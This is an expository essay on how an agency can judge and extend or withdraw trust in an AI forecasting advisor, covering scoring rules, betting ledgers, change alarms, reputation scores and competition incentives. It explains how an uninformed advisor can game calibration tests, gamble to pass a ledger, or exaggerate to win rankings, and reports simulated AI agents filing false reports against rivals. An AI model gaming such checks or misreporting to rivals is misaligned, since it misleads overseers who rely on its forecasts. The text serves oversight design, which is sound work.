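The Brier score splits into two parts, a result usually called Murphy's decomposition. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and assigning each bin a number. One part of the Brier score, the calibration score, measures how far those numbers are from the observed frequencies. Of the deliveries marked 80%, 60% were late, and of those marked 10%, 20% were late. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025.

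The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin. If a fraction *f* of the deliveries in a bin were late, the bin's score is *f*(1 − *f*). The bins here score 0.24 and 0.16, which average 0.20, and adding 0.025 gives back the 0.225. Putting all ten suppliers in one bin would have given 0.24, since four in ten were late. The advisor therefore improved its refinement score by 0.04 by distinguishing late suppliers from punctual ones.

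The overseer can't yet conclude that this advisor exaggerates. Both of its forecasts were more extreme than the observed frequencies, and its lead over the reference would have doubled to 0.05 if it had said 60% and 20%. But with only five deliveries per bin, the difference could easily be luck. Even if 80% and 10% were the true probabilities, the calibration score from two bins of five would average 0.025, the same score the agency found.

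Real records this short can be just as misleading. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who backs the Washington Nationals every time. The fan's forecasts have an average score of 0.27 (lower is better), compared with 0.30 for both the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas odds, and 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019, the Vegas odds were better than FiveThirtyEight on average.

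### Perfectly calibrated and useless

An advisor can be perfectly calibrated, with a calibration score of zero, and still be unable to tell events apart. In an example from Foster and Hart's *Calibeating*, rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A forecaster who said 75% on odd days and 25% on even days would be badly calibrated but far more useful than the second, with a Brier score of 0.06.

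The agency's equivalent would be an advisor that assigns every supplier a 10% chance of failing. If one in ten fails, the advisor is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which suppliers to worry about.

A calibrated advisor can make bold forecasts without knowing anything the analysts don't. Suppose an advisor has only the analysts' figures for a hundred deliveries. The analysts give half of the deliveries a 10% chance of being late and the other half a 90% chance, but the advisor says 50% for all of them. If the analysts are right, 5 of the low-risk deliveries and 45 of the high-risk ones arrive late, so the advisor's 50% forecasts come true half the time. Yet each forecast was 40 points away from the analysts' figure and ignored the information in it. The advisor's Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the analysts' 0.09.

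### Looking only at the disasters

Judging advisors only by whether they predicted the shortages that happened favours those that predict trouble all the time. If the agency reviewed only the suppliers that failed, an advisor that gave every supplier a 95% chance of failing would have a Brier score of 0.0025, where lower is better and zero is perfect. Over all suppliers, with one in ten failing, its score would be 0.81, about nine times the score from forecasting the 10% base rate for every supplier.

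Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random, and compared three forecasters. The first knew the predictable part of each outcome. The second knew only the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast, although most outcomes fell between −2 and 2. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error.

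| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all that is predictable | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows only the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasts were full probability distributions and the scoring rules were proper. The reversal disappeared when most of the variation was predictable, because the best forecaster then predicted the extreme cases too. Supplier failures are hard to predict, so the agency should expect the reversal.

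People often judge experts by whether they warned of a disaster that then happened. Economists who had warned of the 2008 crisis won reputations for foresight. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, though Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder form of the same problem. If the agency counts each failure nine times and each survival once, an advisor that believes the chance of failure is 10% gets its best expected score by reporting 50%. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The score stays proper if the overseer sets each question's weight in advance and applies it whatever the outcome.

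The agency should group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. It should look up what happened to every supplier that the advisor put above 50%, so that it counts the false alarms as well as the hits.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct extreme prediction can be a sign of poor judgement. Their evidence is a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the people who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who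 overreact to a signal often do.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 suppliers will fail. A careful advisor finds strong evidence against only 33 and gives each of them a 60% chance of failing, and 20 of them do. A reckless advisor gives the same 60% chance to 500 suppliers picked at random, and 50 of them fail. Both advisors give every other supplier the reference forecast of 10%.

An overseer who hears only that an advisor correctly predicted a particular failure should think it more likely that the advisor is the reckless one, which predicts more failures. Trust that started at 0.70 would drop to 0.48 because the prediction came true. The whole record clearly favors the careful advisor, which gains about 8 Brier points in total against the reference, while the reckless one loses 125.

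Three years of forecasts for two economic quantities is limited evidence for a general law. The argument also assumes that strong evidence is rare. Where a good advisor can spot most failures, a correct bold prediction still counts in the advisor's favour.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The advisor that said 50% about everything needed the analysts' figures to stay calibrated. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever happens. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to be published.

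*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method. The forecaster uses round numbers such as 40% and 50% and keeps a tally for each. Suppose it has said 40% twenty times and ten of those events happened, two more than 40% implies, and it has said 50% twenty times and six happened, four fewer than 50% implies. Whatever the next event is, the forecaster picks between the two numbers at random, saying 40% with probability two thirds and 50% with probability one third.

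If the event happens, it makes the tally for 40% worse or the tally for 50% better, depending on which number came up. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster sets the odds of choosing each number so that the effects nearly cancel on average in either case, with a small remainder that comes from the gap between the two numbers. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it only makes up for errors in the past record, and the forecaster learns nothing about the event. The randomness matters because an opponent who could foresee each forecast could arrange for rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

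Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides the weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could report the true chance of rain each day and be calibrated. The minimax theorem says that in a finite game with randomised strategies, if every strategy of the opponent has a good reply, then some single strategy works against all of them. So the forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the rainmaker's strategy. Hart shows that 1,000 forecasts are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to ten percentage points, and 8,000 to reduce it to five.

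An AI advisor could end up close to this without anyone intending to cheat, if its developer keeps adjusting it until its calibration chart looks good. Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of the method may help explain why so many forecasters are well calibrated, though they do not claim anyone uses it consciously.

A cleverer test of the same kind does not solve the problem. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reviews a series of proofs about tests that look only at a person's forecasts and what then happened. If such a test reliably passes everyone who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can also pass it by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. The tester then knows the verdict before seeing any data, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change an overseer's trust.

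Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that resists this, but it requires the forecaster to state in advance what it would predict after every possible history, including those that never occur, and the agency can't collect those predictions.

### Why the comparison with a reference helps

The Brier score is harder to game because a forecaster cannot drive it to zero by offsetting old errors with later forecasts. On fair coin tosses, nobody can expect a score below 0.25. But a fixed pass mark makes no sense, because the best expected score depends on how predictable the events are. A mark of 0.20 would fail an expert forecasting coin tosses and pass an ignorant advisor that says 10% about every supplier.

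A reference forecast adjusts the standard to the difficulty of each question. If an advisor has no information beyond the reference, then *p* equals *q*, and its expected gain is −(*r* − *q*)². Its expected gain is therefore zero if it copies the reference and negative if it forecasts anything else. The calibrated advisor that gave 50% for everything loses 0.16 per delivery. As long as the reference is sound, random forecasts can't make up for that loss, however they are chosen.

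An ignorant advisor could still gamble until it got lucky and pulled ahead, then copy the tester's forecasts to keep its lead. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) proposes a test that prevents this. To pass, the advisor's forecasts must make the observed outcomes more probable than the tester's forecasts do, and must also keep differing from the tester's. Judged by the tester's own beliefs about the world, an ignorant advisor is certain to fail in the long run. An advisor that knows the true probabilities fails only if the tester is learning them quickly anyway and so hardly needs an advisor.

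The agency can also count outcomes for each combination of forecasts, such as all the suppliers that the analysts put at 10% and the advisor at 60%. If about six in ten of those suppliers fail, the advisor's forecasts add information to the analysts', but if only one in ten fails, they don't, however well calibrated they look overall. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a formal version, the cross-calibration test, for several forecasters at once. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple comparison can identify which of two experts is informed, within a fixed time and without knowing the true probabilities. The proof assumes that one of the two is informed, which an agency can't take for granted.

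All of this depends on the quality of the reference forecasts. If 30% of suppliers will fail and the analysts say 10%, an advisor that says 30% for every supplier gains an average of 0.04 per forecast without knowing which ones will fail. It deserves credit for noticing the analysts' mistake, but not for insight into any particular supplier.

The agency can separate the two with a method from Foster and Hart's *Calibeating*. The method replaces each of the analysts' forecasts with the failure rate among earlier suppliers given the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, over a long record, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score, whatever the outcomes. If the advisor beats the analysts' original forecasts but not the corrected ones, it has only spotted a general bias.

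The same correction works on the advisor. If its 80% forecasts have come true 60% of the time over a long record, the agency can read the next 80% as 60%, which removes the exaggeration and keeps the advisor's ability to tell suppliers apart. But the correction applies only to the version of the system that produced the record. Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* describes a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than an old, badly calibrated model suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate, well-calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

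## Deciding when to extend or withdraw trust

The agency could learn a great deal about its advisor from a relative score over hundreds of forecasts, but it can't wait that long to decide how far to rely on the advisor. After every outcome, it can let the advisor do more or less, or wait for more evidence. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow such repeated checking because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will eventually find an effect that isn't there. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely publicised study of "power posing" that its lead author later disavowed, partly because the team had checked the effect after about 25 subjects, then after another 10, another 7 and another 5.

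Their review describes tests that stay valid however often anyone looks. The simplest needs only multiplication.

### A running ledger

The agency keeps a score for the advisor, starting at 1. After each outcome, it multiplies the score by the probability the advisor gave to what happened, divided by the probability the analysts gave. If the advisor puts the chance of failure at 60% and the analysts put it at 10%, a failure multiplies the score by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A survival multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. At these probabilities, it takes a little over two survivals to cancel the gain from one failure.

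Suppose the advisor makes this forecast about five suppliers. The first and third survive, and the other three fail. After each outcome in turn, the ledger stands at 0.44, 2.67, 1.19, 7.11 and 42.7. If the agency has set 20 as the level for extending trust, the advisor's score first exceeds that level after the fifth claim.

Now suppose the analysts are right and the advisor knows nothing they don't. The ledger is multiplied by 6 one time in ten and by 0.44 nine times in ten, and the average of those factors is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The same holds for any reference forecast *q* and any report *r*:

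*q* × (*r*/*q*) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*) = *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1

Each forecast is thus a fair bet against the reference, and no report, however bold, can tilt it in the advisor's favour.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, guarantees that a ledger has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 if it starts at 1, never goes below zero and grows only by fair bets. To see why, imagine many ignorant advisors who each stop betting once their ledger reaches 20. Fair bets keep the average ledger at 1. If more than one in twenty reached 20, those ledgers alone would pull the average above 1. The limit holds however long the betting continues, so the agency can check the ledger after every outcome. The true chance is often lower, because ledgers tend to jump past 20. An ignorant advisor that says 60% every time has a little over a 2% chance of reaching 20.

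### What the ledger can miss

An ignorant advisor can pass with one lucky gamble. If the reference gives a supplier a 4% chance of failing and the advisor says 80%, a failure raises the ledger from 1 to 20, which is enough to pass. An advisor that copies the reference stays at 1, so an ignorant advisor has a reason to be bold if it wants to pass. The test doesn't remove that incentive, but it limits an ignorant advisor's chance of passing to 5%. The agency can also require at least ten resolved bold claims before it extends trust, so that one gamble isn't enough. Among 100 ignorant advisors, up to five would still pass on average, which matters when an agency is choosing the best of many.

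One wrong forecast of 100% also sets an advisor's ledger to zero permanently, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". The same 99.9% cap that protects the log score prevents this.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the analysts' figures. If 15% of suppliers fail when the analysts say 10%, each 60% forecast multiplies the ledger by 1.28 on average, even if the advisor picks suppliers at random. The bet is then no longer fair, so the 5% limit no longer holds. The agency should correct the analysts' figures for any known bias before using them in the ledger.

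An advisor can pass a sound test even if its probabilities are wrong. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) give an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. Both are wrong, but a sensible comparison should favour the one who says 60%, and the ledger does. They set three conditions for a comparison. It must ignore who the experts are. An expert who believes their own forecasts must not expect it to strongly favour the other expert. And when something happens that one expert thought much likelier than the other did, it must leave some chance of ranking that expert higher. They prove that essentially only one method meets all three conditions, and it is the ledger in another form. A ledger of 20 becomes a score of 20/21, or 95%, in the advisor's favour. This score compares the advisor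 with the analysts and is not the probability that the advisor is reliable.

### Why bold claims settle the matter sooner

How quickly an informed advisor passes depends on the average logarithm of its multipliers. If the advisor forecasts 60% and the true probability is 60%, this average is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.44, or 0.75 per claim. The ledger must reach 20, which has a logarithm of 3.0, so the advisor needs about four claims by this estimate. The exact average is about five, because the ledger usually overshoots 20. The table shows the same calculation for advisors whose forecasts are closer to a 10% reference.

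| Advisor correctly says | Resolved claims needed to reach 20, roughly |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 15% | 245 |

An overseer can learn from a handful of outcomes whether to trust a very bold advisor, but may need decades of supplier failures to judge one that makes small corrections to the base rate.

Exaggeration still lowers the ledger's expected growth, because that growth is the advisor's lead in log score, and honest probabilities give the best expected log score. If an advisor's evidence supports 40% and it says 60%, it still passes, but after about 13 claims instead of 10. If its evidence supports only 20%, saying 60% gives it a 4% chance of passing on its first two claims. After that, its ledger typically shrinks by about a quarter with each claim, whereas it would eventually have passed if it had said 20%.

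### Withdrawing trust

To test whether the advisor no longer predicts better than the reference, the agency inverts the ratio, dividing the reference's probability by the advisor's. A miss on a 60% forecast now multiplies the ledger by 2.25, and a hit divides it by 6. Four straight misses bring it to 25.6, past the same threshold of 20. If 60% were the correct probability each time, this reverse ledger would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that threshold.

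An advisor that only exaggerates usually won't fail this test. When it gives suppliers a 60% chance of failing, the reverse ledger tends to rise only if fewer than about 31% of them fail. If 40% fail, the agency should treat the advisor's 60% forecasts as 40% and keep consulting it.

A different problem is that a long record of success can delay the detection of a later decline in accuracy. Suppose the advisor has made 20 forecasts of 60% and 12 of the suppliers failed, so its ledger stands at about 3.3 million. If a software change then made the advisor useless, a reverse ledger kept from the first day would need 23 consecutive misses to reach 20.

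Statisticians deal with this by starting a new reverse ledger at every claim and adding the ledgers together. *E-detectors* (2022) gives the general theory of such alarms, and *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) builds one as such a sum. With the alarm threshold set at 200, six straight misses are enough to trigger it, however good the earlier record was.

A standing alarm will eventually go off even for a good advisor. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) explains that people therefore usually set such an alarm by the average time to a false alarm, whereas a one-off test limits the chance of ever having one. If the alarm is set at 200, a false alarm takes at least 200 claims on average, or at least ten years for an agency that gets 20 bold claims a year.

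### Asking whether the advisor is better on average

The ledger tests whether the reference forecasts are exactly right, which few analysts would claim. The agency may care more about whether the advisor's forecasts have been better on average. Choe and Ramdas developed two tools for this question that require no assumptions about how the outcomes or forecasts arise.

A confidence sequence is a range for the advisor's true average relative score, recalculated after each outcome. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every point in the record. For an ordinary 95% confidence interval, this guarantee applies only at one moment fixed in advance. In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, Choe and Ramdas found that ordinary intervals missed the true average at some point far more than 5% of the time, and that the miss rate rose with more frequent checks,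 while their own intervals never missed it. Their method again uses Ville's inequality, with a ledger that grows when the observed average strays from the true one, and puts the edge of the range where that ledger would become improbably large.

An e-process tracks the evidence against a broad hypothesis, such as "the advisor has never been ahead on average". Many different situations would make that hypothesis true, and the e-process grows only if the evidence counts against all of them. If the hypothesis is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the agency chooses to stop and look. In Choe and Ramdas's version, it rises with the advisor's total relative score and falls as the scores vary more.

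In their baseball comparison, both tools showed Vegas clearly ahead of FiveThirtyEight only after about 10,000 of the 25,165 games. By the end, the range for Vegas's lead was 0.0006 to 0.0027 Brier points per game, and the e-process was at 2,979. It took so many games because the difference was so small. An agency will never see 10,000 supplier failures, but it has little reason to care about a lead of a thousandth of a point.

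One forecaster's lead over another can also disappear and return. Choe and Ramdas compared methods for correcting rain forecasts, and in Brussels one method was clearly better than another by 2012. The evidence no longer showed this from late 2012 to late 2015, but it did again from 2016.

A confidence sequence makes fewer assumptions than the ledger, so it needs more claims to show that an advisor has a lead. For an advisor that correctly says 60% against a 10% reference, the simplest formula would need roughly 150 claims, compared with four or five for the ledger. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needs fewer than 150. The agency could reasonably use the ledger for early decisions and a confidence sequence to check them as the record grows.

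### Claims that overlap in time

The ledger's guarantee requires each bet to be fair given the results of earlier bets. Supplier forecasts often break this rule. Suppose all five antibiotic makers depend on one factory, which has a 10% chance of closing and ruining them. An ignorant advisor that gives each maker a 60% chance of failing has a 10% chance of being right about all five, which would multiply its ledger by 7,776. It would pass twice as often as the test is supposed to allow.

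Ramdas and colleagues show that an average of fair bets is fair even when the bets depend on each other. The agency can therefore average the multipliers for claims that are open at the same time and start the next batch only after they have all resolved. The five hits would then multiply the ledger by 6. Batching slows the process. With batches of four unrelated claims, an advisor that correctly says 60% would need two or three batches, so six-month claims would take at least a year.

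Choe and Ramdas offer more refined methods for outcomes that arrive late, but they say a powerful one is challenging to build. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that nobody had yet applied this family of tests to the evidence organisations use to decide whether an AI system is still fit for use.

### Choosing the thresholds

Nothing about the number 20 suits every decision. It comes from the custom of accepting a 5% risk of error. A better threshold depends on what each mistake costs and on how common bad advisors are:

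threshold = (cost of trusting a bad advisor / cost of ignoring a good one) × odds that a new advisor is bad

In an invented example, four in five new advisors know nothing beyond the reference, so the odds that a new one is bad are 4 to 1. If trusting a bad advisor costs €5 million and ignoring a good one costs €1 million, the threshold for trust is 4 × 5 = 20. It falls to 4 if the two costs are equal and rises to 200 if trusting a bad advisor costs €50 million. Getting from 20 to 200 takes about three more claims for an advisor that correctly gives probabilities of 60%, but about 190 more for one that correctly gives 15%.

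Several recent designs for AI agents make it easier to lose trust than to gain it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gets more freedom at a task only when there is evidence of competence and a person has approved the change, but it loses that freedom automatically when quality drops. Automatic withdrawal makes sense if the agent can do damage while people deliberate. For forecasts, it would be a mistake to withdraw trust on very little evidence. With a withdrawal threshold of 5, an advisor would lose trust after missing two straight predictions made at 60% confidence, and an honest advisor has a 16% chance of missing its first two.

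### Separate records for separate questions

An advisor's record of predicting late deliveries is little evidence of how well it predicts insolvencies, and a combined ledger can hide the difference. If an advisor's ledger is 500 for deliveries and 0.05 for insolvencies, the product is 25. The advisor would pass overall, although the reference has been 20 times better on insolvencies, the question the agency cares about most. The same problem arises with time horizons, since an advisor that predicts well three months ahead may be guessing at two years.

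*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) similarly assigns trust to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole. A sales agent may assess new customers on its own but only draft contract terms for a person to read. Legal commitments and large refunds need approval however good the agent's record is elsewhere. The paper does not specify how outcomes should move a skill from one level of trust to the next, but the ledger is one possible method. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, too many failures in one category of incident reduce the agent's authority in that category only.

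In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a system they built to track how far users trust a chatbot and compare this with an estimate of how far they should. They tried it on hiring, financial and legal tasks over fifteen sessions. The estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, and the system's risk-based thresholds failed to make it step in sooner when the stakes were higher. Ding and colleagues attribute both faults to comparing two summary numbers instead of the evidence behind them. Fifteen sessions is a small trial, but the medicine agency could easily make the same mistake by giving its advisor one trust score for everything.

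Splitting the record also gives an ignorant advisor more chances to pass by luck. With ten separate ledgers, it could pass at least one up to 40% of the time. The agency should choose the categories before it sees any results, keep them few, and raise the threshold to 200 if there are ten.

### Reputation scores and escalating penalties

Many online systems use a simpler measure than the ledger. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed one for electronic commerce in *The Beta Reputation System*. It counts good and bad experiences and estimates the chance that the next will be good as (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2). A newcomer starts at one half, and the score becomes more stable as experiences accumulate.

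Such a score is easy to exploit, because someone can build it up through honest behaviour and then use it to offset dishonest behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. The AI agents could report each other for breaking rules, and a confirmed report removed the offender. Some agents filed false reports to remove rivals. These included agents whose only bad training was on unrelated material, such as insecure computer code.

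Ye and Steinhardt gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted. In their most robust scheme, every false report costs more than the last:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / [3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)]

Here *v* is the number of valid reports and *f* the number of false ones. The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent that files 300 reports keeps at least its starting reputation of two thirds only if no more than 9 are false. With a plain Beta score, up to 100 could be false.

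The simulations covered twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The escalating scheme ranked first or second in eleven of them at removing rule-breakers while sparing other agents, and it beat the plain Beta version in ten. A harsher rule expelled any agent after one rejected report, so it punished honest mistakes as severely as lies. It ranked first in five combinations but did worse than random removal in another.

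Escalation would silence the advisors an overseer most needs to hear if it were applied to forecasts. A false report is usually an avoidable error, but four in ten of an honest advisor's 60% forecasts should turn out wrong. The table shows the result of applying each method to ten forecasts, assuming the two reputation scores count a forecast as good when it was on the correct side of 50%.

| Advisor's record | Ledger | Beta score, starting at two thirds | Escalating score |
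|---|---|---|---|
| Says 60% for ten suppliers, six fail | 1,820 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Copies the analysts' 10% for ten suppliers, one fails | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Says 60% for ten suppliers, one fails | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Both reputation scores rank the advisor that copied the analysts above the one that found six failing suppliers, because neither score adjusts for how hard a question was. The escalating score also falls as an advisor makes more reports. An advisor that is wrong once in 100 reports falls to 0.86 after 1,000 reports and to 0.40 after 10,000. The simulations lasted only fifteen rounds, too few for much of this decline to appear.

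Escalating penalties are appropriate for false statements that an advisor could have checked. If the advisor cites a regulator's notice that doesn't exist, the agency can reasonably treat the second invented notice as worse than the first. It should keep that count separate from its record of the advisor's forecasts.

### Old evidence, new versions and a way back

Evidence about an advisor becomes outdated as markets and data sources change. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, gradually shrinks the counts of good and bad results in a Beta score. An advisor with 60 good and 40 bad results might have counts of 30 and 20 a year later. Its score would stay at about 0.60, but ten bad results in a row would lower it to about 0.50 instead of the 0.55 it would reach with the original counts.

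Letting old results fade is riskier with a ledger. Suppose an ignorant advisor has gambled its ledger down to 0.1. If the agency lets old losses fade, the ledger drifts back towards 1 and the advisor can gamble again. With enough repeated attempts, it will almost certainly pass. The agency can let only old gains fade without this risk.

A model update causes the same difficulty. A new version counts as a new advisor, so it starts with a new ledger. But if a developer releases fourteen useless versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. The agency can prevent this by doubling the threshold with each version, from 40 for the first to 80 for the second and so on. The chance of a false pass is then at most 1/40 for the first version and halves with each new one, so the chance that any useless version ever passes is at most 1/20. With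 each doubling, an advisor that correctly says 60% needs about one more claim to pass, while one that correctly says 15% needs about 57 more.

When outcomes take a long time to arrive, testing before release can help. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proposes testing each new version of an AI data analyst on simulated cases where there is nothing to find and measuring how often it raises a false alarm. The test can cover changes to the model and to its instructions. It requires realistic simulated cases, which are much harder to create for supplier failures than for clinical trial data. The agency can at least run the old and new versions on the same live questions. If their answers differ widely, the agency has good reason to give the old version's record no weight when judging the new one.

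An advisor that has lost the agency's trust may also improve. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) keep a running list of forecasting methods that might still be the best, with a guarantee that holds at every point in time. When they applied this approach to predictions of wind gusts, some methods dropped off the list and later returned, either because the underlying weather model had changed or because some methods adapted better than others. A rule of permanent exclusion would have prevented those methods from returning.

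The methods could return only because somebody kept scoring them. The medicine agency should likewise keep asking a demoted advisor for forecasts and log them without acting on them. *The Agentic Company OS* calls this level "shadow". Each attempt to return gives an ignorant advisor another chance to get lucky, so the agency should raise the threshold each time, as it does for new versions. An advisor that correctly says 60% would still need only a few more hits to return.

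## Choosing among several advisors

An agency may have records for several advisors because it kept scoring the ones it demoted, or because it asked five companies for forecasts from the start. If it gives every advisor the same questions and keeps only the one with the best Brier score after a year, each advisor has a reason to exaggerate because its future depends on its rank, even if the scoring rule rewards honesty.

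### How tournaments build reputations

Forecasting tournaments have built reputations this way for years. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, named the top-scoring 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and, according to Witkowski and colleagues, paid for their travel to a superforecaster conference. Metaculus publishes leaderboards that rank tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, ranks models by how well they predict data the entrants haven't seen, and recruiters use the results to decide whom to hire.

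Honesty is still the best policy when the other forecasters' scores are subtracted from a forecaster's own proper score, because the forecaster can't change those other scores. Forecasters gain a reason to be dishonest when a high rank earns a title or a contract and last place is no worse than a place in the middle. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a bonus keeps forecasters honest if it is proportional to their scores, but not if they get it for passing a threshold.

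An overseer who keeps only the top-scoring AI model sets up a winner-take-all contest for the agency's business. This matters even if the models have no goal of winning, since developers may keep whichever versions win.

### When only first place counts

Witkowski and colleagues use an example with two forecasters and one event to show how choosing the advisor with the best score can reward exaggeration. Suppose advisor A believes a delivery has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and advisor B reports 90%. If A honestly reports 80%, it beats B only when the delivery is late, which A expects 20% of the time. If A reports anything above 90%, it beats B whenever the delivery is on time, which A expects 80% of the time. Reporting 91% instead of 80% therefore quadruples A's chance of winning by its own estimate, while worsening its expected Brier score by only 0.012.

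When three forecasters compete, the best one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster says 50%, another 90% and the third 10%. Whether or not the event happens, one of the two inaccurate forecasters wins. The accurate one can win only by making a forecast more extreme than theirs, which gives it a 50% chance.

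Most real forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who are paid according to a proper score and also value beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. In the delivery example, moving from 80% to just above 90% worsens A's expected score by 0.01 but raises its chance of winning the bonus by 60 percentage points. A therefore gains by exaggerating if the bonus is worth more than about 0.017, on a scale where the whole range of the Brier score is 1.

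Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can adjust for exaggeration by competitive forecasters. To do the same, the agency would need some idea of how much each advisor gains from winning.

People do compete this way when there is a prize. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle, reports that there were more than 440 competitors. In a Kaggle interview excerpted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf said he modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, simulated the leaderboard 10,000 times, and looked for the entries that most often finished in the top five, which won prizes. He estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of winning a prize and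 his optimised entries 25%. Some of the gain may have come from submitting two entries instead of one, which the rules allowed.

The blog post *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, by one of the two winners of the 2014 contest, describes the same incentive. It estimates that predicting a single first-round upset with certainty would have raised the author's chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. A team that bet on upsets came third in 2016, and an overseer who had seen only that year's leaderboard might have hired it, but it finished among the bottom 15 in each of the next two years.

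### When the leader plays safe

A forecaster who is already ahead has the opposite incentive. MacKay describes leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting contest in 2010 with a few games left. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and realised that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds. His head of department, in second place, had been submitting the bookmakers' odds all along. The department later switched to log scores, and some players then put 100% on single outcomes in the last games and finished with minus infinity.

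Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that such tactics can still matter however many questions a contest has if one forecaster is far better than the rest, though forecasters had long assumed otherwise. Suppose an advisor picks the likelier outcome for each of twelve deliveries and is right 90% of the time, while its rivals report 50% for every delivery. If it honestly reports 90%, it beats them when at least nine of its picks are right, which has a 97.4% chance. If it reports 70%, it needs only eight, and its chance of winning rises to 99.6%.

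Hedging only slightly improves the advisor's chance of winning, because the advisor would almost certainly have won anyway. The agency correctly identifies its best advisor but gets less useful probabilities from it, because the advisor now forecasts 70% for events that happen 90% of the time.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters in an ordinary contest will report close to what they believe if they are closely matched and each is unsure enough of what the other will say. Each extra point of score then raises the chance of winning by almost the same amount, so maximising the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. This requires each forecaster to believe that its chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. In a very long contest, the better forecaster usually pulls too far ahead for this to hold.

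The result may not help an agency with five good advisors. Each would have to beat the best of the other four, and Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return, though they have not proved it. They suggest revealing less about the standings, so that no advisor knows whether to gamble or protect a lead. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first outcome, which has the same effect. The agency can do this within each quarterly batch of questions and withhold the rankings between batches.

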